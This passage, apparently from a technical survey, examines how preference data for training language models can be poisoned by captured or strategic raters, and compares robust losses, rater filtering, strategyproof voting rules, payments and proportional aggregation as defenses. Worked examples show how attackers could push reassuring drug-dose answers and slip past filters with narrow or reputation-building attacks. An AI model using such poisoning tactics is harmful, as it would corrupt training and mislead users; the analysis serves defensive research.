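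Substituting this into the loss shows that R3M caps the effect of any label at $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the scores give the better answer a 90% chance of winning. A false label then has an effect of 0.5 instead of 0.9, so five honest labels cancel it instead of nine.

The cap protects whichever side has more labels. If raters split 60–40 on a pair, R3M with $\lambda = 0.5$ fits a gap of 0.69, compared with 0.41 under the usual loss. In the earlier drug example, where captured raters supply 500 of 700 labels, switching to R3M raises the false gap from 0.92 to 1.39. With $\beta = 5$, training would then multiply the odds of a reassuring answer by about 1,000 instead of 98.

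Bukharin and colleagues assume that false labels are sparse. If $s$ of $N$ labels are false, they prove that the average squared error in the score gaps is at most of order $s/N$, plus the error that would remain with clean data. As the dataset grows, this bound goes to zero only if $s$ grows more slowly than $N$, which is not the case when an attacker controls a fixed share of raters. The bound also applies to the average over the whole dataset, so the error can still be large on a rare topic such as drugs, whose 700 labels make up only 0.7% of the data.

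This theorem sets $\lambda$ to 1 in the notation used here. At that value the cap has no effect and every correction is zero, so the bound applies equally to ordinary training with bounded scores. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer R3M over ordinary training.

The experiments used smaller penalties and showed a benefit. In one test on simulated robots, the team reversed the labels on the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, which resembles a targeted attack. The table shows each robot's performance, where 1 matches a robot trained on the true reward.

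| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, usual loss | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, usual loss | Ant, R3M | Hopper, usual loss | Hopper, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods failed at 25%.

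The team also added the corrections to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF without reversing any labels. The trained model's answers beat the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 60% under ordinary DPO. On a dataset of summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%. R3M kept its advantage when the team reversed labels at random, but the team didn't test targeted reversals on language models.

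Several other losses assume random errors from the start. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, which assumes that every label flips with the same known probability $\epsilon$ and uses

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-)-\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also assumes fixed flip probabilities below one half. Robust DPO works well when this assumption holds. If 60% of honest raters prefer A and 5% of labels flip at random, its correction recovers the 60%. If an attacker instead controls 5% of raters and has them all vote for B, A's share falls to 57%, and the same correction raises it only to 57.8%.

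In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) seek a loss under which an extremely surprising label has no effect. They prove that ordinary DPO, Robust DPO and three other variants lack this property. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's usual effect by a power of the probability the model gives that label. They use a power of 2, so a label the model gives a 10% chance keeps only 1% of its usual effect.

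Hölder-DPO also estimates how many labels are wrong and which ones. In tests with randomly flipped labels, it outperformed the other losses even when 40% of the labels were false. But it relies on the model giving honest labels a high probability and false ones a low probability. On the drug topic, where most labels are false, it would tend to discard the honest ones.

### When honest raters disagree

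The ranking methods and the robust losses both assume that honest raters report the same truth with some noise. Under that assumption, a label that contradicts the truth is an error, whether an honest or a manipulated rater gave it.

Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely. R3M corrected 1.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF, while Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% were wrong. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that put the figure at 20% to 40% in widely used datasets. The estimates depend heavily on each method's settings. When Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in one dataset, changing one setting moved their estimate from 24% to 44%.

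Honest disagreement, which is common in preference data, could account for many of these supposed errors. Many of the labels that Hölder-DPO removed from HH-RLHF concerned requests that a model should refuse, where both answers gave the information anyway. Raters may have had no consistent way to choose between two bad answers. GPT-4 rated models trained on the remaining labels higher, but a filter that removes labels mainly from one sensitive subject leaves fewer honest labels there, so an attacker needs fewer false ones to outvote them.

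A filter that removes suspect raters can remove a whole minority. Suppose 80% of raters choose the more cautious answer 80 times out of 100, and the other 20% choose it 20 times out of 100. Overall, raters choose the cautious answer 68% of the time. A filter that removes everyone far from the median would remove the entire second group, raising the figure to 80%. A captured rater who chose the cautious answer 72 times would stay, because chance alone often produces a difference that small.

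Simulated data can blur the same distinction. In one experiment, Le Caillec and colleagues represented 30% of the voters with rankings scattered around the reverse of the main ranking. In another, they represented corrupted voters with the exact reverse. A reversed ballot could have come from either kind of voter. Liu and Moitra's guarantee allows less than 10% of ballots to come from outside a single Mallows model, so it would fail for a population with a 30% minority like the one in the first experiment, even without an attacker.

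### Corrupted labels and corrupted people

R3M and the other losses treat each label separately, regardless of who gave it. This wastes information, because a captured rater usually supplies many labels. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies data from many sources that each provide $k$ samples, where a share $\varepsilon$ of the sources is hostile. If the honest sources all follow the same distribution, the best achievable error is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. It would be of order $\varepsilon$ if the samples were not grouped by source.

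The gain arises because a rater's average becomes more predictable as they give more labels. Suppose honest raters choose A 60% of the time, 10% of raters are captured, and the developer removes anyone whose average is more than two standard deviations from 60%. The table shows how far the captured raters can lower A's overall share without being removed.

| Labels per rater | Lowest share of A a captured rater can report | Fall in A's overall share |
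|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6 points |
| 18, as in PRISM | 37% | 2.3 points |
| 65, as in Community Alignment | 48% | 1.2 points |
| 1,473, as in HH-RLHF | 57% | 0.3 points |

HH-RLHF would benefit most if its public files identified the raters.

Differences between honest raters limit this gain. If each honest source may differ from the target distribution by up to $\eta$, the best achievable error is of order $\eta + \varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. Collecting more labels per person, or hiring more people, doesn't reduce the $\eta$ term. Later papers, including *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) and *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020), extend this approach to more kinds of data and to classification, but the honest sources must still follow nearly the same distribution.

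Knowing who gave each label is much less useful against a narrow attack. A captured rater can answer honestly on every subject except the drug, so only the drug labels would reveal the manipulation. If the developer assigns items at random, a rater with 65 labels sees an average of 0.13 drug items, and a rater with 1,473 labels sees about three. Where raters write their own prompts, eight captured raters could each supply about 60 labels on the drug. That number might attract attention, but few honest raters would have labelled enough drug items for the developer to make a comparison.

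## Rules that give raters no reason to lie

Filters and robust losses limit the damage from false labels. A developer can also try to keep raters honest by choosing an aggregation rule that voting theorists call strategyproof. Under such a rule, no rater can lie and get a result they like better than the one honesty would give them, whatever the other raters report.

A majority vote between two outputs is strategyproof. The Borda count is not, because it can reward burying.

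### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that the Borda count's weakness is almost universal. Their theorem covers any rule that meets three conditions:

- It picks a single winner without using chance.
- Raters may hold any ranking of the outputs.
- At least three outputs can win.

Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed rater always gets their favorite among the outputs that can win.

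The main idea of one proof is easiest to see with two raters. Once the first rater has submitted a ranking, the second can still bring about certain outputs. Call these the second rater's menu. Under a strategyproof rule, the second rater always gets their favorite from the menu, and the first rater's favorite, $x$, is always on it. Suppose the menu also contains $y$ but not $z$. Let the first rater rank $x$ first and $z$ above $y$, and let the second rank $z$ first and $y$ second. The second rater then gets $y$. But if the first rater had pretended to like $z$ best, both would have ranked $z$ first and $z$ would have won, which the first rater prefers to $y$. Lying would pay, so no such menu can exist. The menu must contain either $x$ alone, which makes the first rater a dictator, or every output that can win, which makes the second rater one. (The full proof also shows that the menu depends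 only on the first rater's favorite, and that the same case applies whatever that favorite is.)

An and Du point out that a neural network trained to act as the voting rule can still be manipulated if it meets the theorem's conditions, although a developer can measure how often manipulation succeeds and train the network to make it rarer.

The theorem no longer applies if a developer gives up one of its conditions, for example by limiting what raters can disagree about. Suppose five raters disagree only about how long answers should be. Their ideal lengths are 100, 150, 200, 300 and 500 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal. If the developer uses the mean, 250 words, the rater who wants 300 can get exactly that by asking for 550. If the developer uses the median, 200 words, that rater can change the result only by asking for less than 200, which moves the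 result further from 300.

Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that the median is also group-strategyproof in one dimension, meaning that no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members.

### One rater who exaggerates

Answers usually differ in more ways than length. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care about several features at once. In their model, an output has $d$ features, $\phi$, and rater $i$'s reward is the sum of those features weighted by $\theta_i$, written $\theta_i \cdot \phi$. Each of $n$ raters labels $N$ comparisons chosen in advance. (In the paper, $k$ is the number of raters and $n$ is the number of labels.) An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with that rater's true weights.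 A strategic rater picks false weights, then labels as a person with those weights would. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across raters.

Some proposed training methods estimate separately how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an output, then add the weights up. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about humor. Output A scores 1/2 on both features, while B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on humor. The method chooses A because its total reward is 1 and B's is 3/4. If the first rater pretends to dislike humor as much as the second likes it, their weights on humor cancel. The method then chooses B, and the first rater's actual reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

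A lie can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case where one rater ruins the result by overstating a preference on a feature nobody cares about. The table shows a version with 101 raters.

| | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Output B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| True weight of each of 100 raters | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
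| True weight of the last rater | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight the last rater reports | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If every rater reports honestly, A wins with a total reward of 0.99 to B's 0.10. The last rater prefers B because it mentions the brand, but can make B win by claiming to love bullet points instead, which raises B's apparent total to 0.995. The raters' true total reward then falls by about 90%, and the loss would approach 100% if B mentioned the brand less.

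The example only works if the other raters have very weak preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of the 100 would choose A over B only 50.2% of the time, while the liar would choose B 73% of the time. The method lets one fairly consistent rater outweigh 100 who are almost indifferent. If each of the 100 gave accuracy a weight of 1, A's total would be 99 and the lie would not change the outcome.

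### The cost of removing the incentive

A different training method might be strategyproof, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most $1/n$ of the total reward that the best model would give the raters.

The proof treats training as an election. Suppose each of 40 raters gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second, and almost nothing from any other output. A strategyproof training method then acts as a strategyproof voting rule, so unless it uses chance, it must either let one rater dictate the result or be limited to two outputs. Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while the other 39 raters rank B first and A last. The method picks A, for a total reward of about 1, although B would give nearly 40. A method limited to two outputs can do even worse, because all 40 raters may dislike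 both. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the result holds even if the developer knows every reported preference exactly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to methods that use chance. In this version, 40 raters each have a different first choice but share the same second choice. Following a random rater's first choice gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 40.

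The paper's proof for this case overlooks some rules. For example, a developer could draw a rater at random and then toss a coin between that rater's first and second choices. Raters would still have no reason to lie, and the shared choice would win half the time. The shared choice would never win under this rule, however, if every rater had two personal favorites and ranked it third. The limit of $1/n$ may therefore hold for rules that use chance, but the paper doesn't prove it for all of them.

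### The pessimistic median

The $1/n$ limit is a worst case over every possible set of outputs and preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a developer can do much better under stronger assumptions, with a method that replaces the sum of the raters' weights with a median:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to that rater's labels.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the labels could plausibly have come from. The more labels a rater gives, the smaller this range is.
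3. Take the median weight on each feature. Do this for every combination of weights within the raters' ranges, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the lowest reward that any of these possible medians would assign to it.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

Step 4, the pessimistic part, prevents the method from choosing a model whose high reward depends on weights that the labels barely constrain.

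In the example with 101 raters, the median weights are 0.01 on accuracy and 0 on the other two features whatever the last rater claims about bullet points, so output A wins.

The guarantee of honesty holds only if the developer can raise or lower the average level of each feature without affecting the others. In the best model, each feature is then as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if its median weight is negative. With an odd number of raters and no zero weights, this is the direction most raters want. The method therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and a rater gains nothing by exaggerating a weight.

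This assumption fails when features conflict. Suppose the model can produce only outputs A and B from the example about detail and humor. The first rater gives detail a weight of 11 and humor a weight of 5, the second gives them 9 and 4, and the third gives them 2 and 10. The median weights are 9 for detail and 5 for humor, which favor A. The first rater slightly prefers B and can get it by reporting a humor weight of 0, which lowers the median humor weight to 4. Such conflicts are common. An answer can't be both very detailed and very short, and Stanford's textbook chapter gives the example of a highly helpful answer that necessarily carries some risk of harm.

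Even if features don't conflict, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because a small number of labels may give a rater's estimated weight the wrong sign. With high probability, a rater can gain at most an amount of order

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/N},$$

where $\kappa$ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some features. Four times as many labels from each rater would halve this limit.

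If raters are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + n\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor in the second term for how well the comparisons cover the features.

The second term grows with the number of raters. With ten times as many raters, each one would have to provide 100 times as many labels to keep the term the same. With 15 features and all constants set to 1, the term is about 12 for a dataset with HH-RLHF's number of raters and average workload, and about 1,700 for one like Community Alignment. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the loss cannot exceed 2, so these values make the bound uninformative for both datasets.

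The proof that the first term shrinks as raters are added relies on the median weight approaching the average, which doesn't happen in every population. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the average is −0.6, but the median stays at 1 however many raters there are. The method would then keep promoting a feature that a large minority strongly dislikes. It stops raters from exaggerating by ignoring the strength of their preferences, so it also can't respond to preferences that really are strong.

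### Menus, separate votes and random dictatorship

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask what strategyproof training looks like in general, leaving aside how to estimate weights from labels. They also assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features. They show that a method is strategyproof exactly when each rater always gets their favorite model from a menu that depends only on the other raters' reports.

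In a majority vote by 101 raters, for example, a rater's menu contains both outputs if the other 100 are evenly split, and only the leading output otherwise. Burying is possible under the Borda count because an honest ranking doesn't always get a rater the output they like most on their menu.

Nobody has a complete list of the methods that satisfy this condition, so Wojtowicz and colleagues study particular families of them. The first family holds a separate vote on every query (a prompt with two possible answers), and raters report only which answer they prefer. The developer can follow the majority, choose each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote, or use any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely. A rater's total benefit is the sum of their benefits on all the queries. An honest vote can only help the rater on its own query and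 has no effect on the others, so a rater can't gain by lying.

When raters vote on each question separately, they can miss a compromise that all of them would prefer. Suppose three raters vote on three questions, and each rater values a yes on one question at 3 and a yes on either of the other two at −1. If each rater favors a different question, every question fails by two votes to one, even though a yes on all three would have left every rater better off by 1.

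A random dictatorship draws one rater at random and follows that rater's first choice. It is strategyproof because a report matters only if the rater who made it is drawn, and an honest report then gets that rater what they want. The developer has to fix each rater's chance of being drawn before collecting reports, since raters could otherwise gain by reporting whatever raised their own chance.

The developer can hold the lottery once for the whole model or again for each query. Neither requires a separate model for every rater, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that varies its answers at random can give every rater the same expected benefit as the lottery, either exactly or as nearly as the developer likes.

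Like the median, a random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. In the worst case, where a large majority mildly prefers an answer that badly harms a small minority, it can achieve almost none of the best possible total benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this worst case in four real datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. The random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the total benefit, and lost less where people agreed more. On answers from Community Alignment, it left some of the 2,387 raters worse off than if the model had chosen answers at random, but so did ordinary pooled training and a model built to maximize total benefit.

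Ordinary pooled training can amount to a set of separate votes. Suppose every rater always clicks on the answer they prefer, the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training, and it chooses each answer with the probability the fitted scores predict. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rater benefits exactly as much as if the model drew a random rater for each query and followed that rater's click. Under these conditions, burying doesn't help a rater. If a rater who prefers B to A and A to C falsely votes for C over A, the model becomes more likely to choose B over A, but also more likely to choose C over A, and the second effect hurts the rater more than the first helps.

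Two features of real training weaken this result. Raters are often unsure, and one who would honestly choose A 70% of the time can gain by always choosing it. Reinforcement learning also enlarges the gaps between scores, so burying can again benefit a rater, as it did in the earlier example with ten raters.

### Paying raters to be honest

Payments are another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, since a rater who would gain from a lie can be charged for it. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups, such as several hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a model and report how much they value different outputs. Without the right payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its preferences, for instance by understating the value of the output it likes least.

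Sun and colleagues adapt a standard solution called VCG, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It charges each group for the loss its report causes the others. Suppose one group values output B at \$10,000 more than A, and the others together value A at \$15,000 more than B. A wins if everyone reports honestly. The first group could make B win by claiming to value it at \$20,000 more than A, but would then pay \$15,000 for a benefit of \$10,000.

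Hired raters receive money instead of paying it, and often nobody can check whether their opinions are sincere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to older schemes for this, such as peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters' effort as well as their truthfulness, so the incentives they propose also address carelessness.

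Hao and Duan reward honest raters with influence instead of money. They give more weight to raters whose reports later turn out to be accurate, and they prove that a rater who wants influence should then be honest. The method suits questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether a road was congested, but not questions such as which of two stories is more engaging. An attacker could also have a captured rater report honestly for weeks to gain weight, then lie about the one subject the attacker cares about.

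An outside bribe can outweigh any of these incentives. In the VCG example, lying costs the first group a net \$5,000, so a secret bribe of more than that makes the lie profitable. The guarantee Sun and colleagues prove covers only the value a group gets from the model and the payments it makes to the developer. A developer could increase what raters lose by lying, but it would have to do so for every rater on every subject, while an attacker needs to outbid it only for a few raters on one subject.

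### Captured raters have other motives

Strategyproof rules ensure that raters can't get a result they prefer by lying. Captured raters follow the attacker's instructions instead of their own preferences, so these rules give them no reason to stop lying.

A rule can therefore be strategyproof and very easy to capture. A dictatorship with 10,000 raters gives none of them a reason to lie, but an attacker needs to capture only the dictator. The Borda count gives many raters a reason to lie, yet in the earlier example with five outputs and a 60–40 split, the attacker must capture more than 480 of the 10,000 raters. A majority vote between two outputs is strategyproof and much harder to capture than a dictatorship, but at the same split an attacker can change the result by capturing a sixth of the raters.

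Group-strategyproofness doesn't solve the problem either. It ensures that no group can get a result all its members prefer by lying, but bribed raters don't need to prefer the result. Three bribed raters out of five can set the median answer length to any number the attacker likes, even if all three find it absurd.

Strategyproofness deals with only one of the four kinds of rater whose labels may differ from the rest, the strategic rater. Dissenting raters are already honest, and a strategyproof rule gives them no reason to change. Careless raters aren't lying to influence the model, so removing the benefit of lying won't make them read more closely. Paying them according to their effort might.

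A strategyproof rule limits what an attacker can do with captured raters. A rater who sincerely shared the attacker's goal could do no better than to report honestly, so the attacker can't gain by ordering a captured rater to report anything else. The same is true of a coalition, because the attacker could replace its members' reports one at a time with those of sincere supporters, and no replacement would make the outcome worse for the attacker. A coalition can therefore achieve no more than the same number of sincere supporters could. For example, a majority vote between the two leading outputs removes the extra power that a coalition gets from burying under the Borda count. The drawback is that captured raters no longer have to submit strange rankings to be effective, and their reports can look exactly like those of honest dissenters.

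## Rules that cap how far a group can move the result

A small coalition can decide a close vote even under a strategyproof rule. Some researchers therefore look for rules that keep a group's effect on the result proportional to its size.

### A near-tie between two outputs

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues) starts with a near-tie between outputs A and B. A model trained by reinforcement learning without the KL term always gives the leading output, so a few raters who change sides can switch it from always giving A to always giving B.

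The KL term makes the switch gradual. If the old model gave both outputs equally often, the new odds of A over B equal the ratio of A's votes to B's, raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, a 51–49 split makes A appear 55% of the time, and a 49–51 split 45%. At $\beta = 1$ the model would give each output in proportion to its votes, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the all-or-nothing switch.

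### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two answers to a prompt and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it doesn't give each answer a single score, it can represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The developer then looks for the language model

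$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from a rival model $\pi'$. This is a game between two models, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium: no rival can win more than half of its comparisons with $\pi^*$.

During training, the language model writes one answer, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's prediction serves as the reward. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model before training. In a simpler version, the model plays against itself, but *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in this method and proposes a more stable variant.

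Voting theorists knew the solution of this game decades earlier as the maximal lottery. Let $M(a,b)$ be the number of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A maximal lottery gives each output a probability $\pi(a)$ such that

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,M(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every output } b.$$

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning leads to this lottery if indifferent raters click at random. When one output beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. In their example with three colors, blue therefore wins however many copies of red or green the developer adds. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of these colors. It almost always answered red after RLHF and blue after a form of Nash learning. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle,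 Nash learning produced each color about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

When preferences form a cycle, the Nash solution can change gradually as the mix of raters changes. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one type of rater prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, Nash learning gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. If the first type grows to 37% and the others shrink equally, it gives A and B 31.5% of the time each and C 37%. With the same shift in raters, RLHF without the KL term would switch from always giving A to always giving B.

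Two outputs can't form a cycle, so in the near-tie Nash learning always gives the majority's choice and switches as abruptly as RLHF does.

With three outputs, raters can also gain by lying when the outputs are nearly tied. Kim and colleagues describe three groups of almost equal size, whose favorites are A, B and C. Each group is evenly divided over the other two outputs. If A's group is one percentage point larger than a third and B's is one point smaller, A narrowly beats both rivals, and Nash learning always gives A. But if C's supporters all claim to prefer B to A, B beats A by about 66 to 34, and the three outputs form a cycle. Nash learning then gives C 94% of the time, although only a third of raters like it best.

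### Limiting a group to its share

Kim and colleagues define a property that rules out such outcomes, which they call population-bounded manipulability. Take all the raters whose true first choice is output $y$, let $w$ be their share of the population, and let them report any rankings they like. The rule has the property if the probability of $y$ always satisfies

$$\pi(y) \le \gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0, \quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1.$$

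A group can then guarantee its favorite only if it includes every rater. The strictest version has $\gamma_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0$, so a group with 2% of the raters gets its favorite at most 2% of the time. With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1/2$, the limit for the same group is 51%.

Unlike strategyproofness, this property limits what a group can achieve by reporting honestly as well as by lying. A majority vote between two outputs is strategyproof but lacks it, because 51% of raters can get their favorite every time. The Borda count and maximal lotteries also lack it.

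A random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of a rater drawn at random, meets the strictest version of this cap. If an attacker controls 40 of 10,000 accounts, the rule has a 0.4% chance of drawing one of them, no matter how anyone votes.

The difficulty is that a random dictatorship needs to know each rater's first choice, while RLHF data contain only comparisons of two outputs. Kim and colleagues show that pooled comparisons can't always reveal how many raters have each first choice:

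| Raters' rankings | First choice A | First choice B | First choice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third rank A, B, C; a third B, A, C; a third C, A, B | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two-thirds rank A, B, C; a third C, B, A | 67% | 0% | 33% |

In both populations, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer B to C. A training method that uses only these figures must produce the same model for both populations, but a random dictatorship would give different results.

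### Estimating shares from comparisons

Pairwise data do put an upper limit on each group's share. Everyone whose first choice is $y_i$ prefers it to every other output, so the group can't be larger than the output's worst result,

$$u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y).$$

Kim and colleagues' method gives each output a probability proportional to this limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

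In both populations in the table, the limits for A, B and C are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the method produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Whichever population is real, every group gets its first choice at least three-quarters as often as its size warrants. With only two outputs, the limits equal the vote shares, so the result is exactly proportional.

Pairwise data may contain very little information when there are many outputs. If half of raters put one output first and the other half put it last, it can tie with every rival, and the rivals can also tie with one another. A method that uses only pairwise data could not distinguish this population from one in which every output has the same number of supporters. So no such method can guarantee every group more than $2/m$ of its proportional share, where $m$ is the number of outputs. With 20 outputs, the limit is a tenth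 of that share.

The method satisfies population-bounded manipulability with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1/2$. A group with share $w$ can't push the other outputs' limits below the shares of raters who sincerely put them first, which add up to $1-w$. The probability of its own favorite is therefore at most

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w},$$

where $u$ is the limit for that favorite before any lies. If a coalition has 2% of the raters and everyone else ranks its output last, $u$ is also 2%, and the output appears at most 2% of the time. If the output would win at least half of the votes against any rival, the bound rises to 34%, but nearly all of those votes come from raters outside the coalition.

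The table compares the rules when honest raters split between A and B and rank three other outputs lower. The attacker takes control of randomly chosen raters and has them rank B first and A last. The figures show how often the model produces A before and after the attack.

| Rule | 60–40 split, 10% captured | 51–49 split, 3% captured |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF without the KL term | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
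| Nash learning | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |
| Random dictatorship, or Kim and colleagues' method | 60% → 54% | 51% → 49.5% |

When honest raters clearly prefer A, Nash learning protects it completely because burying doesn't reverse any majority. Under the proportional rules, the coalition always has some effect, but never a large one.

### The trade-off with choosing the majority winner

No rule can both give every group some representation and always choose an output that beats all others by majority. With a 60–40 split, the second requirement means giving A every time, which leaves B's supporters with nothing. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise, in which the probability of each output is proportional to

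$$u_i\, e^{\kappa u_i}.$$

(The paper writes $\beta$ for $\kappa$.) At $\kappa = 0$ this is the method described above, and as $\kappa$ grows, the model gives the majority winner more often. With two outputs and $\kappa = 10$, a 60–40 vote for A makes A appear 92% of the time. But a larger $\kappa$ also makes the result sensitive to small groups again. In a near-tie at this setting, each percentage point of the vote changes how often A appears by about six percentage points.

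The team tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons at a time. People preferred the recommended film to one chosen at random 78% of the time with RLHF, 77% with Nash learning and 60% with the proportional method at $\kappa = 0$. The proportional method gave every group at least 49% of its share, while RLHF and Nash learning left some groups with nothing.

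The films also provide the only measurement of resistance to manipulation. When a group lied to promote its favorite film, that film's probability rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with $\kappa = 1$.

The evidence is weaker for language models. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on simulated preferences among ten colors. At $\kappa = 0$, the worst-represented group got only 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. In another test, 80% of simulated raters wanted answers suitable for a young child, and 20% wanted answers that only a specialist could follow. The worse-represented group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO. When the groups disagreed about friendliness instead, the figures were 50% and 38%. None of the language model tests included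 an attack.

### What a 2% share means

Under a proportional rule, captured raters who make up 2% of the population can determine roughly 2% of the outputs. For tone or style, this may do little harm, since an honest 2% of users with unusual tastes would get the same share. For dangerous advice, it could be unacceptable. If a model answered a million questions about drug doses, 2% would be 20,000 bad answers, whereas a majority rule would give none if nearly all honest raters rejected the bad advice. A developer who wanted proportional results for matters of taste would need a different rule for questions where any wrong answer can injure someone.

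The attackers' share also depends on whether the developer counts labels or people. In the earlier drug example, captured raters supplied 500 of the 700 labels, so a model that answered in proportion to labels would still give reassuring answers 71% of the time. If those 500 labels came from eight people, the 200 honest labels came from 200 people, and the developer counted each person once, the attackers' share would fall to 4%.

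### A fixed limit for each rater

Counting people doesn't help if no honest person has rated the answer in question. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, study this problem for sites with far more items than anyone can review. Their solution limits each rater's effect to a fixed amount, regardless of how many others have voted. A rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one rater changes the score of any item by at most $L$:

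$$\big|\mathrm{score}_a(\text{all raters}) - \mathrm{score}_a(\text{all except rater } i)\big| \le L.$$

Adding $B$ captured raters can therefore move a score by at most $B \times L$. If scores are unbounded, neither the mean nor the median has such a limit. Even with the median, a single rater can set the score of an item nobody else has rated.

Allouah and colleagues fix the median by adding one term. If rater $i$ gives the score $\theta_i$, their quadratically regularized median is

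$$\arg\min_z \left( \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - \theta_i| \right).$$

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. Each rater in effect pulls the result toward their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The first term pulls the result back toward zero like a spring, with a force of $z/L$. Adding a rater changes the total force by at most 1, so the result moves by at most $L$ before the spring offsets the change.

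The median's jump in the earlier panel shows the difference. Five honest raters scored an answer 2, four scored it 9, and captured raters then added more 9s. The table uses $L = 0.5$.

| Captured raters | Ordinary median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 19 | 9 | 9 |

The limit applies to honest raters as well. If one honest person gives a new answer 9 and nobody else rates it, its score is 0.5. The score reaches 9 only when 18 people have all given it 9. A developer who lowers $L$ to weaken attackers therefore has to wait longer for good answers to get the scores they deserve.

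### Putting raters on a common scale

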